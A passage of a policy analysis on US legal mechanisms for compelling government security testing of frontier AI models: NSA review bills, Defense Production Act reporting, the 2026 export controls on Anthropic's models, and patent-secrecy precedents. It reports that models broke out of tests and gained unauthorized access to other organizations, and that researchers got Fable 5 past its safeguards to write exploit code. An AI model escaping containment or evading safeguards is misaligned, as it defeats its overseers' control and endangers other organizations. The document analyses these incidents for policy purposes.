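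The developer and the NSA could also dispute when the 30 days began. If they began as soon as the developer gave the NSA access, the developer could use up the time by sending its training records late. If they began only when the NSA declared the submission complete, the agency could delay the start by repeatedly asking for more documents. A fixed checklist in Commerce's regulations would prevent most of these problems. Congress could also let the NSA ask a court, with the evidence under seal, for more time to test the few models that need it.

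### A milder version in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already proposed a compulsory NSA review with much weaker consequences. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on July 21 as S. 5061, would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The access would explicitly include the model's weights and the software needed to run it.

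The NSA would share security guidance based on its tests, but the bill calls this guidance voluntary, so a developer could ignore all of it and release the model on the 22nd day. The bill also includes a version of the Senate Intelligence Committee's test bed, without the requirement that companies consent. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could use the test bed to see how an unreleased model would affect their systems.

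A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to cover. The NSA, NIST, CISA, the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary would each choose some of its members, and the Secretary would also appoint outside experts, including some from AI companies. The Secretary would sponsor all of them for Top Secret clearances, and members could not vote on matters that would directly benefit their employers. The board would partly address the complaint that the June order leaves no outside expert to catch an error in the threshold. But the Act does not delay developers' duty to give the NSA access, so the duty could apply before the board had decided which models were covered.

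The enforcement rules are lenient. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, the fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, or at least $36.5 million for a full year. The NSA controls when its guidance arrives, so a delay by the agency could increase a company's fine.

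Warner's bill and the American AI Security Act would both give the government information and a short time to prepare, but only the Act would let it require the company to fix the model. If the tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, Warner's bill would let the company decide what to do.

### Why the sponsors want a mandate

On the day Trump signed the June order, Gottheimer said its voluntary process "lacks real teeth" and argued that the process "shouldn't be optional", though it also "can't be bureaucratic" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He acknowledged that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but said the country couldn't trust that this would always be the norm.

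Without a mandate, a company decides whether to cooperate at a bad time, when its model has turned out to be unusually capable and a competitor may be about to launch one. A developer that has volunteered every model so far can still withhold the next one. A mandate would also stop a careless company from gaining a month on a careful one by skipping the review. This argument holds even if no company is malicious and all of today's leading developers are cooperating.

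Gottheimer also argues that outside testing organizations can't replace the government because they lack security clearances. This is a weaker argument for requiring companies to submit to testing. It explains why the government should do some of the testing, but a cleared agency can also test models by agreement, as the NNSA did with Anthropic. The shortage of clearances also seems partly fixable, since Warner plans to sponsor outside experts for them.

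The incidents of 2026 gave the mandate's supporters their most vivid evidence. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic warned that its own models had also broken out of tests and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. These were real intrusions by models whose developers had agreed to government testing. They show that a company can misjudge what its models will do, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company assess them too.

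But both companies were testing their models internally, so a review before release would probably have come too late, as it would have under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Two other proposals come closer to addressing such incidents. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help organizations find and stop dangerous agents on their own networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

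Supporters can also point to how the government restricts models without such a law. Lau and colleagues report that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Critics in both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls. Developers might find a statute with a fixed procedure and a 60-day limit easier to work under, but it would prevent such ad hoc restrictions only if Congress also limited the government's older powers.

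### What OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The call came nine days before Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill, so it was not an endorsement of the bill. A company could support national rules that require private audits, for example, without wanting the NSA to set conditions on its releases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory third-party testing in June, in his response to the executive order, though the tester would not necessarily be the government. In September he suggested that frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which at Anthropic would include desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators inside the building could notice a dangerous internal test months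 before any release, when a review limited to the final weeks would not yet have begun. However, they would be there only at the company's invitation, and they might not have the clearances for classified tests.

### Staff and delay

The NSA would need enough testers to meet its deadlines. If ten developers each submitted three models a year, the agency would have an average of two or three reviews under way at a time with 30-day reviews, or about five with 60-day reviews. That seems manageable, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a staff of roughly 30, though those evaluations may not have been as thorough as a binding review would need to be.

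The NSA's workload would depend heavily on the definition of a substantial modification. If each of the ten developers submitted an update every month, the NSA would have 10 to 20 reviews under way at once. Submissions would also bunch up, because companies often launch models within weeks of their competitors. The NSA's budget and staffing are classified, so the public couldn't easily tell whether Congress had given it enough for the work. The staff and money Gottheimer asked for in November were for CISA, to help defend water systems, hospitals and power grids.

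Developers will object to the delay even if the NSA has plenty of staff. The maximum review is twice as long as the June order's voluntary 30-day window, and a company can't refuse it. A review can overlap with launch preparations only if the model is almost finished, since a large change to the model might require another review. Gottheimer replies that the bill isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation, which is fair if most reviews end within 30 days and few require repairs. A mandate would also delay American competitors equally, unlike a voluntary process, but it would not delay a Chinese developer that sells only abroad.

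### An examiner that also breaks into computers

The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When it finds a weakness, its two jobs can call for opposite decisions.

During its review, the NSA might find a sentence that makes Osprey reveal its users' files. If the NSA tells the developer, the developer will fix the flaw for every customer, including a foreign ministry whose files American intelligence wants to read. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw against the ministry, but criminals may find the same sentence and use it against an American hospital. Ordinary software poses the same danger. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had exploited for its own operations before Microsoft learned of it.

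The NSA could have its own reasons to restrict a model that is good at finding flaws in other companies' software. For up to 60 days, the agency would have a powerful hacking tool that the public didn't. It could use Osprey to find weaknesses in foreign networks, and it might prefer that the public version be released later or without this ability. A recommendation to restrict the model could be entirely justified on safety grounds and also suit the agency's own operations, and the developer couldn't tell which reason had decided it.

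The June order creates the same conflict, but a developer that distrusts the NSA can stay out of that process. A mandate would remove that option, so Congress would have more reason to add protections.

The NSA's defenders can reply that the agency has strong reasons to report flaws. The military and the intelligence agencies use commercial models themselves, so an undisclosed weakness in one could expose the networks the NSA is supposed to protect. The government also has a Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. These are real restraints, but the NSA takes part in that process, and the decisions are mostly secret. A clearer rule would require the agency to tell a developer about every serious weakness it found in a submitted model, with exceptions only if officials outside the NSA approved them and informed Congress. Excluding the NSA would make the cyber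 tests worse, because nobody else knows as much about foreign hackers. It would be better to let the NSA run those tests and have another agency help write the binding recommendations.

### Reasons the developer may not see

A binding recommendation based on classified evidence would be hard to contest. The NSA might tell a developer to stop its model from discussing a type of industrial valve because intelligence showed that a foreign group was studying those valves. The developer could check whether its new filter worked, but not whether the filter was needed. If the filter also made the model useless to engineers, the developer would bear the loss and could not argue that the threat was exaggerated.

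Large companies could reduce this problem by employing cleared staff to hear the reasons. The NSA could also write its reasons in a form that the company's staff may read, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs for Anthropic. Neither method gives the developer an independent judge, so Congress could create a cleared panel outside the NSA to hear appeals. The appeals would need their own deadline, or they would undo the benefit of the 60-day limit.

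### Open-weight and foreign models

A compulsory review could do the most good for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, but it could also hurt their developers the most. Many fixes that work for a closed model, such as filtering requests or watching for suspicious customers, don't work once people run the model on their own computers, and users can often train away a model's refusals. If the NSA found a serious danger, the only effective recommendation might be to keep the weights private, which would amount to a ban for a company whose business depends on open release.

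Supporters can answer that nobody should publish a model dangerous enough to need such a restriction. But a foreign developer with no American business, such as a Chinese company, could ignore the mandate and publish one anyway, and any NSA recommendations made after the release would not be binding.

Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, deals with a small part of this. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would protect federal networks from flaws or hidden behavior in the models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a Chinese model to attack a hospital.

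For these reasons, a domestic mandate would mainly give defenders more time. If American models reach a dangerous ability several months before foreign ones, a review that delays the spread of that ability gives hospitals and utilities those months to prepare. This benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up, while the burden on American developers stays about the same.

### Two committees and a new Congress

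The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles commercial regulation, and the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. The referral follows the bill's own division of labor, but it also means that two chairs can slow the bill down. After the bill's introduction, Congress had only 54 days to enact it before the term's end on January 3, 2027, when unenacted bills lapse. By November Gottheimer was already talking about the next Congress, where he wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure.

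The incoming Congress will be friendlier to regulation. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House started with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. But Democrats haven't agreed on who should write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

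Democrats also disagree about what those laws should contain. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, did not support the Great American AI Act draft that Trahan wrote with Obernolte. The draft's successor on safety, the FRONTIER Act, is in the Energy and Commerce Committee, as is Gottheimer's bill. The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In November Trahan was revising the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Congress could combine year-round audits of companies with NSA testing of their models before release,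 but a committee with limited time may prefer one civilian system.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he rejected industry leaders' calls to slow down and suggested that strong regulation could drive their companies into bankruptcy. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, House Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans to join them, and Senate Democrats would need 11. The sponsors' more realistic route is probably the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto and which often carries the Intelligence Committee's legislation.

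## Compelling developers under existing law: defense production and export controls

A president who vetoed the American AI Security Act would still have some power over developers, because older laws let the executive branch demand information from companies and restrict what they export. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his administration used export controls against two Anthropic models, which forced the company to take them off the market. Congress didn't write either law to have AI models tested, and critics said in both cases that officials had stretched the law.

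### A power to ask questions

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its best-known sections let the president require factories to fill defense orders first and pay companies to expand production. Section 705 only lets him require companies to provide information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, usually collects the information. In November 2026, for example, it joined the Pentagon in planning a survey, which Newsroom America links to the act, of about 500 manufacturing organizations on what holds back 3D printing in the defense industry.

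Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, turned this power on AI. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require continuing reports from companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models or intended to. They had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from spies and hackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
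- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any dangers.

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that the Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills later used. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading public model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the main threshold, so the order mainly concerned the next generation of models. It also covered planned training runs, so the government could learn of a model before it existed. MIRI later criticized the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for lacking this kind of early disclosure.

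The order required companies to report test results but gave officials no access to the models. If a company's red team spent two days asking a model about pathogens and found nothing alarming, the company had to report that finding. Officials might notice that two days was very little time, but they could not repeat the test.

### From a survey to a standing rule

Commerce began demanding reports in early 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned to start within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A developer that planned in March to begin training in August would have had to give notice by April 15. If BIS had sent its questions on May 1, the answers would have been due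 on May 31, two months before training began. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

BIS never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and his administration called the reporting requirement overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Section 705 did not change, so a later president could restore the requirement with another order.

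No court decided whether the survey power could support such a duty. Republican officials and technology trade groups argued that a study of an industry ends at some point, whereas BIS wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company trained large models. The government could fairly reply that the statute lets the president act "by regulation" and require companies to keep records, powers that would make little sense if he could only send out a single questionnaire. But that language concerns the administration and enforcement of the act, while the sentence about industry studies refers only to obtaining information.

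The objection about purpose is harder to answer. BIS said that the armed forces would come to rely on these models, so the government needed to know how many companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and well protected. That reasoning justifies questions about the theft of model weights, but it is a weaker reason to ask whether a model would help someone make nerve gas, which has little to do with the capacity of American industry. Grabow (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool by steadily expanding what counts as national defense.

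An ambitious official could use section 705 to demand access to a model itself, since the section mentions inspecting "premises or property" and model weights are literally information. But such a demand would go well beyond anything Biden's order attempted, and it would raise constitutional questions about taking trade secrets. The act's power to prioritize defense orders looks no better suited. The government could order a copy of a model for testing, but the rules for these orders generally let a company decline to supply something it doesn't sell, and an unreleased model is not yet on sale.

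The survey power also depends on a law that keeps expiring. In November 2025 Congress moved the act's expiration date from September 30 of that year to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense law then moved it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, February 2026 update). A few sections are permanent, but section 705 is not, although its text purports to provide a two-year grace period after the act lapses.

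By the summer, lawmakers were trying to renew the law for longer. The DPA Modernization Act would extend most of it by five years and add conditions on when a president may direct production (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Representative Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would extend the law to September 30, 2031, without other changes (U.S. House of Representatives). Another proposed amendment would add a rewrite of the law to the same bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

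The administration kept using the Defense Production Act after its September expiration date. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that Trump invoked it in October to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Congress had therefore probably extended the law again briefly, most likely in the stopgap funding law that runs until December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists that date as the deadline for several expiring authorizations, with the defense bill also unfinished. A reporting duty under section 705 could lapse because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

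### The letter of June 12

Export controls gave the Trump administration a much stronger hold on a developer. The events of June and July 2026 overlapped for Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
| June 12 | Receives the license letter and disables both models | |
| June 26 | May restore Mythos 5 to approved organizations | Releases GPT-5.6 to approved partners only |
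| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| July 1 | Restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| July 7 | | Announces a public launch after more government testing |
| July 9 | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The Commerce Department usually restricts an export by publishing a rule, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter privately telling one company that a specific export needs a license. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

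Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required the company to apply for a license before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "until further notice", according to News Times (2026), which quotes a copy seen by Bloomberg. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He did not describe the flaw that worried him, so Anthropic had to work it out from conversations with officials.

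### Why Americans lost access too

The letter restricted foreigners, so an American customer could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under the letter, a German student in Boston needed a license, as did Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

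An export letter's power to stop domestic sales therefore depends partly on whether a company verifies its customers' citizenship. A developer that already did so could have kept serving Americans. If developers start verifying citizenship, perhaps because of this episode, the next letter may disrupt domestic sales less.

The restrictions cut off many of the people the administration most wanted to help. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's control over access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for the European Union to build its own AI.

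### Testing before the letter

Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If that is right, a different part of the government restricted the model three days later.

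A report from Amazon apparently changed officials' minds. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same flaws and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

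These are the company's own results, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome. But comparing a model with its rivals is the right approach, and the government also used it in its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is also easy to check, and Commerce has not published a different result.

The administration says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about a reported complaint to the White House from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and when pressed he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reports. His testimony fits poorly with Transformer's conclusion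 that CAISI's evaluations barely affected the outcome. The two accounts are compatible only if officials had CAISI's results but decided mostly on other grounds.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that an export expert told Reuters Commerce had never used. A separate regulation allows Commerce to send is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

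The law firm finds several problems. Customers use Fable by sending text to Anthropic's computers and reading the reply, so no software leaves the country. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate this access, which suggests that at least its sponsors think the bureau can't do so now. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner.

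The government's best reply is that the danger lies in the model's outputs. If a foreign spy agency asks for a working exploit and receives one, something harmful has crossed the border even though the weights haven't. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrow reading of the letter as an attempt to control dangerous outputs. This argument would support rules about the outputs themselves, or about users in the listed countries, but it doesn't easily support a ban that covers ordinary uses, such as a French accountant getting help with a spreadsheet.

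The speed of the decision also drew criticism. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal agreement and that this one had no interagency review. Four House members from both parties, including Obernolte, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 law's requirements for interagency review and public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contained twelve questions, including whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily and whether it had judged every company's models by the same standard. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's authority. The court probably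 had little left to decide once the controls were lifted.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, controlled exports of chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so Mills is legally wrong to call the June letter the first American export control on model weights. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and declined to enforce it, so the controls on weights were never really put into practice. The June letter does seem to be the first time Commerce stopped a company from offering a particular model. Mayer Brown adds that, if the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, apart from its weights or source code, that was also a first for the department.

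### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials almost daily, and its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick in person. The company was under pressure to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing and was last valued at more than $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's sources said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once they were satisfied on security.

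On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, roughly 100 according to Mills. The permission included foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off the market until the second agreement, which came 18 days after the original letter.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers bore some of the burden of the settlement. CAISI tested both the safeguards in place when Commerce acted and the new ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

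Lutnick wrote in his letter of June 30 that Anthropic had also promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. When a new model advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. It calls some of these commitments a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government. The full list would amount to most of what the American AI Security Act asks developers to provide, though without a duty to follow the testers' recommendations. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick said his department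 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI received no such letter, but the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

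OpenAI agreed and sent the government the names of prospective customers. The government responded with its views, and only the cleared customers got the model. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders, and shouldn't become the long-term default. It described its cooperation as the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

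CAISI continued testing during the limited release, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. The public launch came 13 days after the preview. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but gave no details, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Altman thought government testing was good if the process was understandable, fair and quick.

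Officials disagree about what to call this. CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* says that a source told Axios the administration had given OpenAI a green light, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Axios reports that a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that all the testing had been voluntary. The official was right about the law, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best models overnight, and Lutnick himself used the word "approve" about Fable.

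OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate besides the threat. Axios' source said the company had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, and the June order had already asked developers to take part in early testing. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 13-day delay came from fear. Kessler made the threat plainer at his hearing the next month. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

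### What each power can force

A president can use the Defense Production Act to force a company to disclose what it knows about its own model, but not to delay the model's release. Even the power to force disclosure depends on the act being in force and the courts accepting the purpose. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a large developer, but the possibility of a prison sentence would worry its executives.

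An export letter requires a company to get a license, which is close to a ban for a service with millions of unverified users. Lutnick's letter did not order any tests. They came out of the bargaining, because Anthropic needed the controls lifted and CAISI's approval of the new safeguards could help justify lifting them. The bargaining also produced promises about future models, backed by Lutnick's power to restore the controls. So the government has come closest to compulsory testing by making a company accept it as a condition of staying on the market. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls this a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan.

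The export-control power works much less well as a system of testing. Commerce published no standard for what a model had to pass, set no deadline for its decision and offered no appeal. Anthropic had cooperated with testers before the launch and lost its models anyway, so other developers can't assume that cooperation will protect them. The power is also weak against open-weight models, because export rules generally exempt published technology. If a court agreed that remote access isn't an export, the letter would stop working against the closed models too.

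On the day it shut down Fable, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. A president who didn't want to wait for Congress could combine the two older powers by demanding test results under section 705 and sending an export letter to any company whose results alarmed him. That would punish the developers who tested most thoroughly and reported most honestly, unless officials could also test other companies' models.

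## Precedents: secret patents and privately developed nuclear technology

Export controls restrict what a company may send to foreigners. Two laws from the early Cold War go further and let the government stop Americans from telling anyone about technology they developed with their own money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventors who seek patents, and the Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who works out certain nuclear secrets. Both are precedents for compulsory security review of private technology, but they were designed to keep information from spreading, not to find out what a product can do.

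### How a patent application becomes secret

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. A published patent on a new warhead fuse would therefore show foreign armies how to build it. Congress first let the government withhold such patents in 1917, but only in wartime, and the 1951 act (35 U.S.C. 181–188) extended the practice to peacetime. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a highly critical report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that Congress never explained why peacetime secrecy was necessary.

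When someone files a patent application, staff at the Patent and Trademark Office compare it with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret, and the latest public edition dates from 1971, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). It includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If the subject is on the list, the office shows the application to the defense agencies that might object to its publication.

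An agency then decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security." The law gives this decision to the agency's head, who usually delegates it. If so, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The office can point out that the invention is already public, but it can't refuse to issue the order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only think that disclosure "might" do harm.

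Secrecy orders vary in severity, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains. The mildest restrict exports and let the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest classify the invention, so the owner must store the application securely and tell nobody. Anyone who willfully breaks an order by disclosing the invention risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent.

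The agencies try to decide within six months because after that an applicant without a secrecy order may file abroad. The American AI Security Act would put similar pressure on the NSA by making release the default. A queue can use up much of the time available. In January 1980 the Patent Office had about 27,000 applications waiting for security screening, a backlog of 64 working days. That was roughly half of the six months, and the defense agencies had not yet seen the applications.

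An order lasts a year, and the agency can keep renewing it if it determines each time that the national interest still requires it. During a declared national emergency, an order stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, so agencies didn't have to reconsider their orders annually until 1979.

The applicant can ask for the order to be lifted and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, but it is difficult to argue against the order without knowing why the agency objected, which the applicant may not. A developer contesting an NSA recommendation that relies on classified evidence would have the same problem.

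The owner may also claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, and may sue if the offer is too low. Between 1945 and 1980 the Defense Department received 29 claims, although the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders over four decades. Ten of the claims were denied. It is hard to prove how much money an invention would have made when the order kept it off the market. Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled the next year for $63,000.

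### How many inventions are secret

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover government-sponsored work.

Officials call secrecy orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. The Patent Office counted 21 new ones in fiscal 2020, 29 in 2021, 1 in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. Hansen puts the number of new orders for 2025 at 18. The Patent Office's table doesn't show how many older John Doe orders remain in force.

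The office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Orders on private inventors averaged about 15 a year in 2020–2024, or about one for every 40,000 applications. IPWatchdog also says that only about 50 applications a year are placed under any kind of order. That was about right for fiscal 2020, but in fiscal 2024 the office issued 356 new orders, 145 of them the export type.

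Screening on this scale works because reading a description takes little time. There are at most a few dozen frontier models a year, but each takes weeks to test.

### A cipher device and a voice scrambler

Two secrecy orders from April 1978 show how the system treats inventors outside the defense industry. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios that was to cost about $100, far less than the devices already on sale. Both applied for patents and received secrecy orders at the NSA's request.

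Nicolai's group had filed in October 1977. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the order came nearly six months later and didn't state who had asked for it or why. The NSA had already tried to get the inventors' cooperation. Time reported that the agency offered them research contracts and then consulting work, and that they turned down both before the government blocked the patent.

Neither the NSA's research directorate nor its communications-security staff wanted to classify the scrambler, according to a declassified agency history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One senior official noted that it used well-known techniques and that many similar systems were already public. The inventors couldn't use these objections in an appeal because they didn't know about them.

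Davida's order raised a different legal question, which was whether the NSA was entitled to request it. The House committee read the act to mean that when an agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request an order. The patent Davida eventually received acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation. If the grant gave the foundation such an interest, only the foundation could have requested the order. The committee noted that nobody had settled how much of an interest an agency needed for this rule to apply.

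Both inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months because of the publicity rather than through the appeal process. No judge ever ruled on either order. The inventors' patents issued in 1980. At the end of that year, the House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

Withdrawing an order can also end a lawsuit before the court decides the main issue. In the later Air Force case, the court held that the inventors no longer had standing to bring a First Amendment claim after the orders were withdrawn (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An agency that expects to lose can therefore avoid an unfavorable precedent by withdrawing its order.

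### Information that is secret from its creation

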